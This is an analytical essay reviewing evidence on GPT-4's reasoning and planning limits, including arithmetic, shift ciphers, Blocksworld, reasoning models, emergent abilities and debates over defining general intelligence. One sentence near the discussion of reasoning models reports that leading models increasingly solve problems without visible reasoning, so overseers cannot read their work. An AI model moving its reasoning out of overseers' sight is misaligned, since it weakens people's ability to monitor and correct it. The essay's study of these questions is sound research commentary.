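*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example, in which a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 in total and the pen is $2 cheaper. When asked for the price of the pen before the explanation, GPT-4 answered $1.25. In its explanation, it set up the right equation and correctly priced the pencil at $2.25, but then subtracted $2 and got $1.25. When asked for the explanation first, it correctly concluded that the pen costs 25 cents. This is only one run of each prompt, but it is hard to see why GPT-4 would get that subtraction wrong unless its earlier answer had influenced it.

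Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* reports the same behaviour on a problem designed to require thinking ahead. GPT-4 had to construct a three-digit prime number. It chose the digits 2, 3 and 7 and asserted that 237 was prime because only 1 and 237 divided it, but 237 is 3 × 79. A 9 in the last place would have given 239, which is prime.

The Microsoft team also asked for a poem whose last line was the exact reverse of its first and still made sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and ended with "Crowd the across voice his heard I", which reverses the words correctly but makes no sense. The mistake was in the first line, which it needed to choose with the last line in mind. "Morning is bright", for instance, would have become "Bright is morning". *Paper Review* (Sharick, 2023), a set of slides about the Microsoft paper, summarises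 the team's view that GPT-4 coped well with local constraints on a text and badly with global ones like this.

### Writing out the steps

A model that answers 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 immediately has to write the first digit of 41,170 before it has written down either product. GPT-4 did much better when the team told it to think step by step, write down all the intermediate steps and only then give the solution. It could then find 13,224 and 27,946 separately before adding them. Its accuracy on problems of this form rose to 100% for numbers between 1 and 40, and to 90% for numbers up to 200.

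Other testers measured what GPT-4 could do without written steps. Loeber, in *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, asked it to reply with only a number and tried 20 problems of each length. GPT-4 was right 95% of the time when multiplying two numbers under 100, 30% of the time with three numbers, 5% with four, and never with more. McCoy and colleagues found that it multiplied 46% of pairs of three-digit numbers correctly. The team's longer sums contain two such products. If GPT-4 got each product right 46% of the time and always added them correctly, it would solve about one sum in five. This estimate is rough, because McCoy and colleagues tested the public model on numbers up to 999, but it suggests that writing out the steps made a very large difference.

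The position of the wrong digits fits this explanation. According to *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), GPT-4 was perfect at multiplying two-digit numbers and almost always wrong with four-digit ones. Yet other researchers had noticed that the first two and last two digits of its four-digit products were nearly always correct. Those digits take little calculation. For 7,342 × 8,156, the last two come from 42 × 56, which ends in 52, and the first two come from rounding to 7,300 × 8,200, which is about 59.9 million. The middle digits of the answer, 59,881,352, depend on carries from throughout the calculation.

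Bubeck said that GPT-4 often skipped a step even when asked to write them all out, which he called a hallucination by omission. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023) describes a more laborious approach, with prompts that reminded GPT-4 how to do arithmetic by hand. The prompt for addition started from 0 + 0 = 0.

### Planning in the head and on the page

The Microsoft team blamed next-word prediction itself, but the blogger who had been unimpressed by the rhyming proof offered a milder explanation, that GPT-4 couldn't carry out steps or plan outside the text in front of it. If he was right, it should be able to plan in writing.

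The sums and the pen puzzle support the blogger. But the team wrote that the model's sequential way of working sometimes caused a deeper difficulty that asking it to work step by step would not fix. They distinguished incremental tasks, where each added word or sentence is progress, from discontinuous ones, which depend on a sudden idea. Bubeck described such an idea in his own solution to the MIT equation. Newport reports that he noticed the 7 and had "kind of a eureka moment" when he saw that fourteen was seven times two.

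The idea that a task requires a flash of insight fits the poem better than the equation. Someone without that insight can still solve the equation by checking the four numbers in turn, each with a line of easy arithmetic. The poem is harder to divide into steps, though a writer could draft the last line first or discard a dozen bad openings.

In 2024 Newport took the pessimistic view much further and argued that language models could never truly plan, however large they became, because their design was static and didn't allow them to repeat a computation or explore possibilities. One of his readers replied that this limit applies only while the model is producing a single token. Each token then becomes input for the next, which creates a loop, so a model can write a plan and follow it. The reader was right, which removes Newport's reason for saying that models could never plan.

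Writing out the steps solved the problem of where to keep the working, but GPT-4 still had to choose the right steps. The blogger himself remarked that walking GPT-4 through a plan was the opposite of it being able to plan. The steps of a multiplication are already known, so *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested later versions of the model on invented school problems in which they had to work out the order of the steps. All the arithmetic used remainders after division by 5, to rule out calculation errors, and the prompt included five worked solutions. GPT-4 Turbo was almost guessing on problems that needed nine or more operations, and GPT-4o on problems that needed eleven or more. The models calculated quantities that the question didn't require, or tried to calculate one before they had the values it depended on.

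The single pass may not be such a strict limit either. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a small two-layer network that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. When researchers added a training objective that taught it to keep track of running sums, it reached 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. The network was much smaller than GPT-4 and devoted to multiplication, but the experiment shows that a failure to calculate internally can come from the training rather than from the network's design.

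### Embers of autoregression

McCoy, who later debated Bubeck in Berkeley, and his colleagues had another explanation for GPT-4's odd mistakes, based on its training in autoregression, or generating text by repeatedly predicting the next word. They argued that a system trained this way should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

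Researchers used shift ciphers to test whether GPT-4 does better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". Decoding means moving every letter back by the same amount, which is equally hard for any shift. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and the researchers found it about 60 times more often in web text than a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded about half of the sentences with a shift of 13 but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its accuracy was 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used. For every other shift, it was below 3%. In one case, GPT-4 turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

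Other tasks showed similar gaps.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from one letter of each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order, with 82% and 80% accuracy, and web text mentions the two orders for numbers about equally often. This result makes it less likely that GPT-4 did worse at sorting words in reverse simply because sorting backwards is harder.

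The probability of the answer mattered too. With the familiar shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But if the model decodes imperfectly, wrong messages keep some probability, and the second factor can determine which message it produces. For example, if the hidden sentence contains "a bridge of their owl", the letters might favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1. If "own" is a thousand times more likely in that position, the combined odds favour "own" by 50 to 1. McCoy and colleagues don't assume that GPT-4 carries out this calculation, only that its errors should look as though it did.

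These results complicate both explanations of the failures in planning. Decoding a cipher requires no foresight, because each letter can be shifted separately. GPT-4 decoded more accurately when asked to write out its steps, but it still did better on common shifts and likely sentences. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed to its arithmetic mistakes. When McCoy and colleagues rewrote the three-digit numbers as words in alternating capitals, GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell from 46% to 17%.

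McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some of these tasks were harder than others for language models, not that the models were incapable of them. They did not test people, who also do better with practice, though their performance probably varies less from one cipher to the next. GPT-4 seemed unable to judge which tasks were hard for it. The researchers collected fifteen of its wrong answers on three of the difficult tasks and asked it to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10, and it gave a rating of 1 every time.

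### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, is a benchmark of planning problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many come from Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Putting B on C first would satisfy part of the goal but leave A stuck under both blocks.

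*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 35% of 600 such problems with three to five blocks. It had solved about 30% in earlier tests, and Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM that accuracy had improved from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That improvement supports the Microsoft team's weaker claim, but a score of 35% doesn't support "strikingly close to human-level performance", though Valmeekam and colleagues give no human score on these problems for comparison.

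They also disguised the same 600 problems by replacing the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones. The logic stayed the same, but GPT-4 solved just one problem, or 26 if the prompt included a worked example. Because the disguise might well confuse a person too, the researchers gave GPT-4 a key for translating the problems back into ordinary Blocksworld. Language models are good at translation, so a solver that could combine translation with planning should have come close to 35%. GPT-4 reached 10%. It evidently had trouble combining abilities it had separately, and much of its success on the undisguised puzzles must have depended on their familiar wording.

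### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It was trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought, so users no longer had to ask for the steps. In this training, the model writes out attempts at a problem, and the kinds of attempt that earn a reward become more likely. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this with training that only reduces errors in prediction. For the equation above, predictive training would favour text that resembles an explanation, whereas a reward for reaching 99 would favour checking the 9, rejecting it and going on to the 4, even if few people write down their failed attempts.

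OpenAI kept the exact method and the chains of thought secret, but outsiders could repeat the old tests, and Valmeekam and colleagues did so within a week. On the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, o1-preview scored 97.8%. On the disguised ones it scored 52.8%. It scored 37.3% on a new version disguised with random strings, which it couldn't have seen in training. No earlier model had reached 5% on the disguised problems.

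o1-preview was much less reliable on longer problems, solving 23.6% of those with six to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible, and for 54 it produced a full plan that couldn't work. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

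Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 offered no guarantee of correctness. A second study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), paired it with a separate program that checked its plans, which supplied the guarantee and improved the results. This is sensible engineering but weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the planner Fast Downward can only solve planning problems that someone has first described in a formal language, while o1-preview worked from a description in English and could also write poems.

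McCoy's group also repeated its tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's o1-preview made words from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also still did better when the answer was more likely. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it generally used more tokens on the unlikely ones.

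In 2025, Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cited an Apple study in which newer reasoning models still failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs require 1,023, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. This was a real weakness, but Marcus's larger conclusion, that reasoning models would not get the field back on track, has held up poorly. The mathematical proofs of 2026 required far longer arguments than these puzzles, and nobody had published a procedure for finding them.

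### Was this the new paradigm?

According to Sharick, the Microsoft team considered addressing GPT-4's limitations with a "slow-thinking" mechanism that would oversee the fast one that predicts words. The team also mentioned outside tools, built-in long-term memory and predicting more than one word at a time.

Reasoning models do think slowly in the sense the team wanted. They can try an idea, detect that it fails and start again, which GPT-4 seldom did after producing a wrong answer. Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a large reasoning model because it differed so much from its predecessors, but their best guess was that OpenAI had built it on top of an ordinary language model, probably a modified GPT-4o. As far as outsiders can tell, the same network generates the plan, the objections to it and the answer, still one token at a time, with no separate component overseeing the process.

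Bubeck guessed in 2023 that next-word prediction might be good enough for training, and that the way the model generates its reply would have to change instead. With o1, OpenAI changed the training and let the model write for longer, but the basic way it produces each word seems to have stayed the same. McCoy and colleagues thought their results reflected both kinds of training. In their view, o1 should do well on ciphers because OpenAI had trained it to reason, but should still favour likely sentences because it had probably also learned from predicting text.

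It is therefore fair to call this a new training paradigm, and the team deserve credit for seeing that GPT-4 lacked something important. They were wrong if they meant that a model producing one word after another could never plan. The blogger's explanation held up better for GPT-4, but it describes the newest models less well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. These models now do some of the work inside the network that GPT-4 could do only in its written output, and the people overseeing them can't read it there.

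## What the cases share: selected examples and a closed model

The Microsoft team counted GPT-4's right answers in arithmetic, so later researchers could easily check those results. It also counted how many of the 100 recent LeetCode problems GPT-4 solved. For the unicorn, the proofs and the stories about beliefs, it mainly showed readers a prompt and GPT-4's reply.

| Case | How the team judged GPT-4 | Comparison with people |
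|---|---|---|
| Unicorn | Looked at the drawing | None |
| Programming | Ran the code and counted passes | Users of practice websites |
| Proofs | Read them | None |
| Stories about beliefs | Read the answers | None |
| Arithmetic and planning | Counted correct sums, read the poem | None |

The quantitative results have held up best. Hou and Ji's programming scores, for instance, were very close to the team's. Bubeck's statements that GPT-4 was superhuman at coding and had a theory of mind hard to tell from an adult's have held up less well. He had based them largely on his own use of the model.

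### Nine eggs and a laptop

In answer to the egg-stacking question, GPT-4 proposed stacking the book, the eggs, the laptop, the bottle and the nail in that order. It also advised leaving space between the eggs and laying the laptop screen down and keyboard up, according to the New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) called the plan plausible.

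"Plausible" is a roughly fair description of the plan. Eggs roll on a hard book cover, and leaving gaps between them doesn't stop them. Most laptops are bigger than most books. The instruction about the screen and keyboard describes an ordinary closed laptop, but a stricter reader might count it as a mistake. Trying the plan with real eggs would test it better than reading it.

The reply still has value as an existence proof, because one good answer is enough to refute the belief that a program trained only on text could never work out such an arrangement, as long as the program hadn't already seen the answer. Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove a similar limit on reasoning, and GPT-4's solution to a problem at his meeting with Gates was evidence against that limit in the same way.

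But the team claimed that GPT-4 had general ability, which depends on how often a model succeeds and on how many kinds of task. A model that solves only one such puzzle in 20 will sometimes get the first one right. The risk grows when testers choose which replies to show. If a model has probability p of answering each question well, the chance of at least one good answer to n questions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

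With p at 10% and 20 questions, this comes to 88%. Readers can't work out a success rate from a collection of good replies unless they know how many questions the testers tried. Nothing suggests the Microsoft team went looking for lucky successes, and it published many failures. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of research on ChatGPT and GPT-4, notes that the team tried only a small number of its own physical-reasoning tasks, and that nobody had yet assessed the models' common sense thoroughly.

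*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) reports that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tried a question of the same type on GPT-4, using a marshmallow, a toothpick, a full glass of water and some pudding in a bowl. GPT-4 proposed sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. It added that the stack might not be very stable.

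Her example has the same weakness as the team's. It may be harder, because it includes nothing like the book or the laptop, which gave GPT-4 two flat surfaces to build on. Even if the two questions were equally hard, one success and one failure would fit any success rate from about 1% to 99%.

The general argument in Mitchell (2023), *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, is stronger. She pointed out that examiners expect a person who answers one question correctly to manage a very similar one. ChatGPT had earned an A+ on a business-school exam question but gave an incoherent answer when she asked it a different question about the same concept. She also warned that a system can learn a shortcut. One program that classified skin tumours relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours included one more often. Later tests of GPT-4 supported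 her argument. Its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar ciphers and disguised block puzzles that had the same logic as the familiar ones.

### A controlled version of the test

Mitchell recommended the advice of the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who compared testing AI to testing children. Frank proposed that testers give several versions of each question and systematically vary the underlying concept.

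To vary the egg question, a tester could draw objects at random from a long list of household items, so that nobody picks combinations a model handles well. Some versions would change only the wording or the order of the objects. Others would change the physics, for instance by replacing the laptop with a cushion or putting the eggs in a carton. With three balls and an orange, the right answer would be that no stable stack exists. The original question is a good test partly because the obvious rule of putting the flattest things at the bottom fails, leaving the bottle standing on bare eggs. That rule should fail in many of the new questions too.

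The tester would ask the model each question perhaps 20 times, in fresh sessions, because its output is partly random. This repetition measures how reliably the model answers one question, but finding out how far the ability extends requires many different questions. If the model solved 70 of 100 different questions, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

Bubeck had complained that some abilities can't be marked against an answer key, but stacking can be, because a stack either stands or falls. *ESI-Bench* (2026) takes its answer key for stacking from a physics simulation. The simulation stacks two or three objects in every possible order, lets them settle and checks that each one is still on top of the one below. An object counts as upright only if it tilts by less than about 26 degrees.

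A simulator can also carry out a model's written instructions. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics*, asked models how to climb a two-metre platform with a one-metre jump, using two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder. They recorded whether each model chose the right objects and what share of the objects stayed in place. ChatGPT scored 33% for stability when it answered freely and 67% when it had to answer in one sentence. A version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 100%, but only because it mentioned a single object, which had no other object to fall off. The egg test would therefore also need to require models to use every item on the list.

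People would still have to judge the answers to vague instructions. They shouldn't know whether a person, GPT-4 or an older model wrote each answer, and someone should first put all the answers into the same format, because GPT-4's fluent style might give it away. Two people should mark each answer independently to show how often they disagree, as readers did over the olympiad proof.

A group of adults should answer the same written questions, because calling GPT-4 "strikingly close to human-level performance" requires measuring human performance. Testers can't assume a question is easy because it looks easy to them. When Strachan and colleagues gave people altered stories about beliefs, the participants failed on half of the alterations. Even with a human comparison, the experiment would measure only stacking. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, told Heaven that it's reasonable to test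 a system on a particular task but not to use that task to make claims about its general abilities.

The closest real tests of GPT-4 support the weaker claim that it was more general than earlier systems. *NEWTON* (2023) is a benchmark on the physical properties of everyday objects, with questions such as which of a wind chime, a persimmon, a cupcake or a pair of shears should go at the bottom of a box. GPT-4 averaged between 72% and 77%, depending on the wording, while an older OpenAI model averaged between 58% and 60%. In one of the eight groups of questions, a change of wording raised GPT-4's score from 65.5% to 88.5%.

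A prompt can make an even bigger difference. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 block-stacking problems unaided and 59.3% with worked examples tailored to those problems. A tester who tries only one prompt could therefore badly underestimate or overestimate a model.

GPT-4 was weaker when it had to judge stability from a picture. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), an image-reading version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a tower of blocks would stay up, but was fairly good at naming the blocks' colours from top to bottom. Newer models have improved on everyday physics. On one category of trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93%.

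### The missing training data

Researchers couldn't find out exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, however carefully they designed their tests. Marcus thought this made the paper's main claim impossible to test seriously. He compared the companies to Coca-Cola, which can keep its formula secret but shouldn't expect scientific credit for it. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) similarly argues that without the training data, nobody can tell whether a model has learned a rule or is retrieving an answer from memory.

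They were too pessimistic. Without using the training data, testers compared problems from before and after the training cutoff, counted copies on GitHub, disguised familiar puzzles and wrote new stories. These tests showed that GPT-4 relied on memory for some answers and on skill for others. Marcus also wrote in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance* that essentially none of GPT-4's rumoured cognitive feats stood up. Strachan and colleagues' results contradict this, since GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of their main tests.

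Heaven describes two other ways to reduce contamination. OpenAI and Microsoft tested GPT-4 on medical licensing exam questions from behind a paywall. The psychologist Taylor Webb turned Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, into new sequences of numbers. GPT-3 scored higher than a group of undergraduates on some of his reasoning tests, but it gave absurd ways to move gumballs between two bowls, a problem children solve easily. Mitchell admired the study but thought replacing pictures with numbers had made the puzzles easier for a program.

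The Microsoft team was therefore right to want new questions, but it could have written many more of each kind and counted the answers.

Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis told him that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, testers have to keep writing new questions, because later models may have trained on the old ones. The secrecy about training data still matters most for the unicorn drawing, because outsiders can't search the data for possible sources.

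### A version nobody else could run

Outsiders couldn't run early GPT-4, and even a publicly available model can be hard to test twice. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy cite an earlier finding that ChatGPT's behaviour could change substantially as OpenAI updated it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) lists the closed nature of GPT-4o as a threat to reproducibility. It also left out another OpenAI model because a single answer cost about $1.50. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) ran open models three times on a stacking benchmark but closed ones only once.

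Access to early GPT-4 seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Hou and Ji's programming scores suggest that the public version was about as capable, and other researchers found the same mix of impressive successes and elementary mistakes in it. But outside researchers can't establish how often early GPT-4 would have drawn a recognisable unicorn, because they couldn't ask it for more drawings.

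### Peer review and Microsoft's money

The team put its paper online without waiting for peer review, and Marcus predicted that its main claim would never pass it. He thought the claim was too open to interpretation, and asked whether a calculator or Siri could also count as an early, incomplete AGI. Reviewers probably couldn't have obtained the training data, but they could have asked how many prompts the team had tried and insisted on a human comparison. Kosinski's study of false beliefs became much stricter between its first release and its publication in 2024, though critics such as Ullman may be partly responsible. But publishing quickly let outsiders start testing the GPT-4 claim within days, and these outsiders did more thorough work than an ordinary peer review.

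Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, according to The Register (2023), two months before Microsoft employees released the paper. The investment was a good reason to check their results, but it doesn't show that the results were wrong. The team reported failures that an advertisement would have left out, and the outside programming scores give no sign that the team inflated its numbers.

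The paper's wording is easier to criticise. According to the Siebel School, Ringer said that promoting such systems as highly intelligent encourages people to trust them even when they are deeply flawed.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

GPT-4 also impressed people because its abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that one of Google's models could not translate at 8 billion parameters, could at 60 billion, and could explain jokes at 500 billion. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results.

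Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵ and gets 5(1 − p) digits wrong on average.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
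|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 24% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that arithmetic performance in GPT-3 models jumped from almost complete failure to frequent success as model size increased, if only perfect answers counted. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, performance improved smoothly, because the number of wrong digits fell steadily. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

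They didn't test GPT-4, but the same arithmetic applies to the egg question, which has five kinds of object. Suppose ChatGPT had a 75% chance of placing each kind correctly and GPT-4 had a 95% chance. GPT-4 would then place all five correctly about three times as often, and someone who saw one reply from each could easily conclude that only GPT-4 understood the problem.

The improvement would still be real, and Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models do perform better. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports a reply from Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to stacking eggs, since one badly placed object can ruin the stack.

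Some jumps also remain under more gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and found that their exam performance began to rise sharply once their prediction error fell below a certain level. This happened whether performance was measured by the number of right answers or by the probability the model gave to each right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with different random starting points to add numbers and found that their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous score.

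Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concluded that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. They would prefer evidence of an internal mechanism that explains the new ability, and proof that altering it changes the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the prompts as well as the scoring and the mechanism. Outsiders could vary GPT-4's prompts but couldn't examine its internal workings.

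### Patterns inside simple models

Even researchers who can look inside a model may read too much into what they find. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) responded to a claim that Llama 2 had learned a map of the world. Other researchers had given Llama 2 place names and used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the numbers inside a network, to recover each place's latitude and longitude.

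Altmeyer and colleagues produced a rough map with an untrained network. They gave it coordinates blurred with random noise and mixed with other data, then fitted a probe to its internal activations. The probe could recover the locations because the input already contained them. Llama 2 received only place names and had to supply the locations from what it had learned, so the two cases are less close than they seem. The researchers also found meaningful patterns in bond yields with a standard statistical method that nobody had linked to AGI.

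The researchers made a better case with a language model that classified sentences from the US central bank. A probe could predict inflation from the model's internal numbers, which might suggest that the model understood something about the economy. They then wrote sentences about growing and shrinking numbers of birds. The probe predicted high inflation when the birds increased and low inflation when they declined, though the effect was weaker than with sentences about prices. The probe was evidently responding partly to words about rising and falling.

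None of these experiments tested GPT-4, and the Microsoft team had based its claim on the model's replies. But Altmeyer and colleagues' recommendations apply to both kinds of evidence. They wanted researchers to start by assuming that a model's output only reflects patterns in its training data, then design tests that could prove this wrong. Unlike Bubeck's story about GPT-4's advice on the argument with his wife, the missing-horn experiment came close to meeting that standard, because a memorised answer would have failed.

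### Exploring and interacting

Bubeck himself wanted to run controlled experiments on small neural networks. He told Microsoft Research that trying to understand intelligence by looking at GPT-4 was like trying to understand the phases of water by looking at a waterfall in summer and again when it had frozen. To understand those phases, physicists needed small experiments with pure water.

This supports the defence that exploration must come before measurement. Nobody could have planned a test of GPT-4's theory of mind without first noticing that it might have one. But exploration can only suggest what to measure, and the team drew a conclusion about general intelligence before anyone had done most of the measuring.

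Bubeck was still defending exploration two years later, when he and Bender debated on 25 March 2025 whether language models understand or only mimic their training data. Bender and her co-authors had popularized the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such models in 2021. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bubeck argued that benchmarks don't show understanding, and that people can judge it only by interacting with a system and probing how deep its understanding goes. He also suggested asking whether a chatbot had helped its user understand something.

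Bender replied that a chatbot's words make sense only because its users interpret them. She said the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence, including publicly available data. In her view, output that looks like reasoning shows only how closely a system models its training data.

Conversation can mislead. Mitchell recalls ELIZA, a 1960s program that filled in sentence templates but still gave some people the impression that it understood them. But a tester can use follow-up questions to expose a lack of understanding, for example by asking GPT-4 to justify the missing step in its olympiad proof. Moore and colleagues' persuasion game shows that researchers can also score an interaction by a fixed rule. Bubeck's method could therefore produce good evidence if testers decided in advance what to ask and what would count as a failure.

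Bender's standard may be impossible to meet. If a model's output can only show how well it fits its training data, then even a proof of an unsolved theorem would not be evidence of understanding.

At the end of the debate, Bubeck called language models both parrot and spark. He described understanding as a continuum and said the balance was shifting along it. If he is right, the useful question is how far along that continuum GPT-4 was, which can't be determined from a few impressive conversations.

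## Whether breadth amounts to general intelligence

If every success in the Microsoft paper was sound, GPT-4 drew the unicorn without a drawing to copy, wrote its programs without relying on memory, gave a complete olympiad proof, and answered questions about characters' beliefs for the right reasons. One program would have shown skill in drawing, coding, mathematics and everyday psychology, which would establish the weaker claim that its abilities are broad. The stronger claim, that this breadth amounts to general intelligence, would still depend on which abilities make up general intelligence and how many of them a system can lack, and no experiment on GPT-4 can settle that.

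### Seven abilities

The team borrowed its definition of intelligence from psychology. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes it as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, seven abilities. The evidence on each ability in GPT-4, some of it from the public version, is as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4's record |
|---|---|
| Reason | Found the main idea of an olympiad-style proof, but seldom recovered from an early mistake |
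| Plan | Solved 35% of simple block-stacking puzzles |
| Solve problems | Solved 40% of recent medium programming problems and 11% of hard ones at the first attempt |
| Think abstractly | Put the horn back on the altered unicorn, but failed almost every block puzzle in disguise |
| Comprehend complex ideas | Scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam |
| Learn quickly | Used an invented software tool after reading a description of it |
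| Learn from experience | Kept nothing from one session to the next |

Gottfredson also said that intelligence is more than book learning or "test-taking smarts", so the bar exam is weaker evidence than it looks. In an interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck said that a user could invent a tool by making up a set of commands, explain in plain English what they did, and have GPT-4 solve a problem with them. The next day the user would have to explain them again. Even within a session, GPT-4 didn't always learn quickly. A worked example hardly helped it with the disguised block puzzles.

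Gottfredson didn't specify how many of the seven abilities are necessary. According to Newport, Bubeck addressed his MIT talk to listeners who cared about solving problems, thinking abstractly and comprehending complex ideas, which were among the abilities GPT-4 was better at. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* reports that the team judged GPT-4 favourably except on planning. Learning from experience was a clearer gap than planning, since GPT-4 could plan a little but couldn't retain anything from one session to the next.

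The team's definition of AGI was stricter than its definition of intelligence. *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023) quotes it as covering systems with broad capabilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, "at or above human-level". GPT-4 didn't reach that level in planning or learning, so it was not an AGI by the team's own definition. The claim therefore depends entirely on the words "early" and "incomplete".

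### Where the definition came from

Gottfredson wrote her statement in reply to critics of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that racial groups differ in intelligence, mainly for genetic reasons. She sent it to 131 academics, who could sign it but not revise it, and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, seven said it didn't represent the mainstream, and four disputed its conception of intelligence. The Wall Street Journal printed the statement in December 1994.

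The definition is one of 25 points in a list. Other points gave the average IQ of black Americans as about 85 and that of white Americans as about 100, and left open the possibility that the gap is partly genetic. Mainstream scientists reject genetic explanations of such gaps.

Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, objected to the team's use of this source. After they told Bubeck about the statement's context, he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna think this didn't go far enough. In their view, the idea that people or machines have a measurable general intelligence is racist in origin, and no test can measure it.

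The statement's origin is a good reason not to cite it as a neutral authority. But the sentence the team used contains no claim about race, and someone who rejects the rest of the statement can still think that intelligence includes planning and learning. Bender and Hanna report that, with that definition removed, the revised paper offers only a preliminary one with no references to psychology, which gives readers less to test the claim against.

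Applying the definition to a machine raises a separate problem. Psychologists began to speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call the factor these tests share *g*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that this pattern doesn't prove a common cause, so *g* may be no more than a convenient summary of test scores. Either way, the pattern lets an examiner infer a good deal about a person from a few tests, but the same inference is unsafe for a model as uneven as GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on it.

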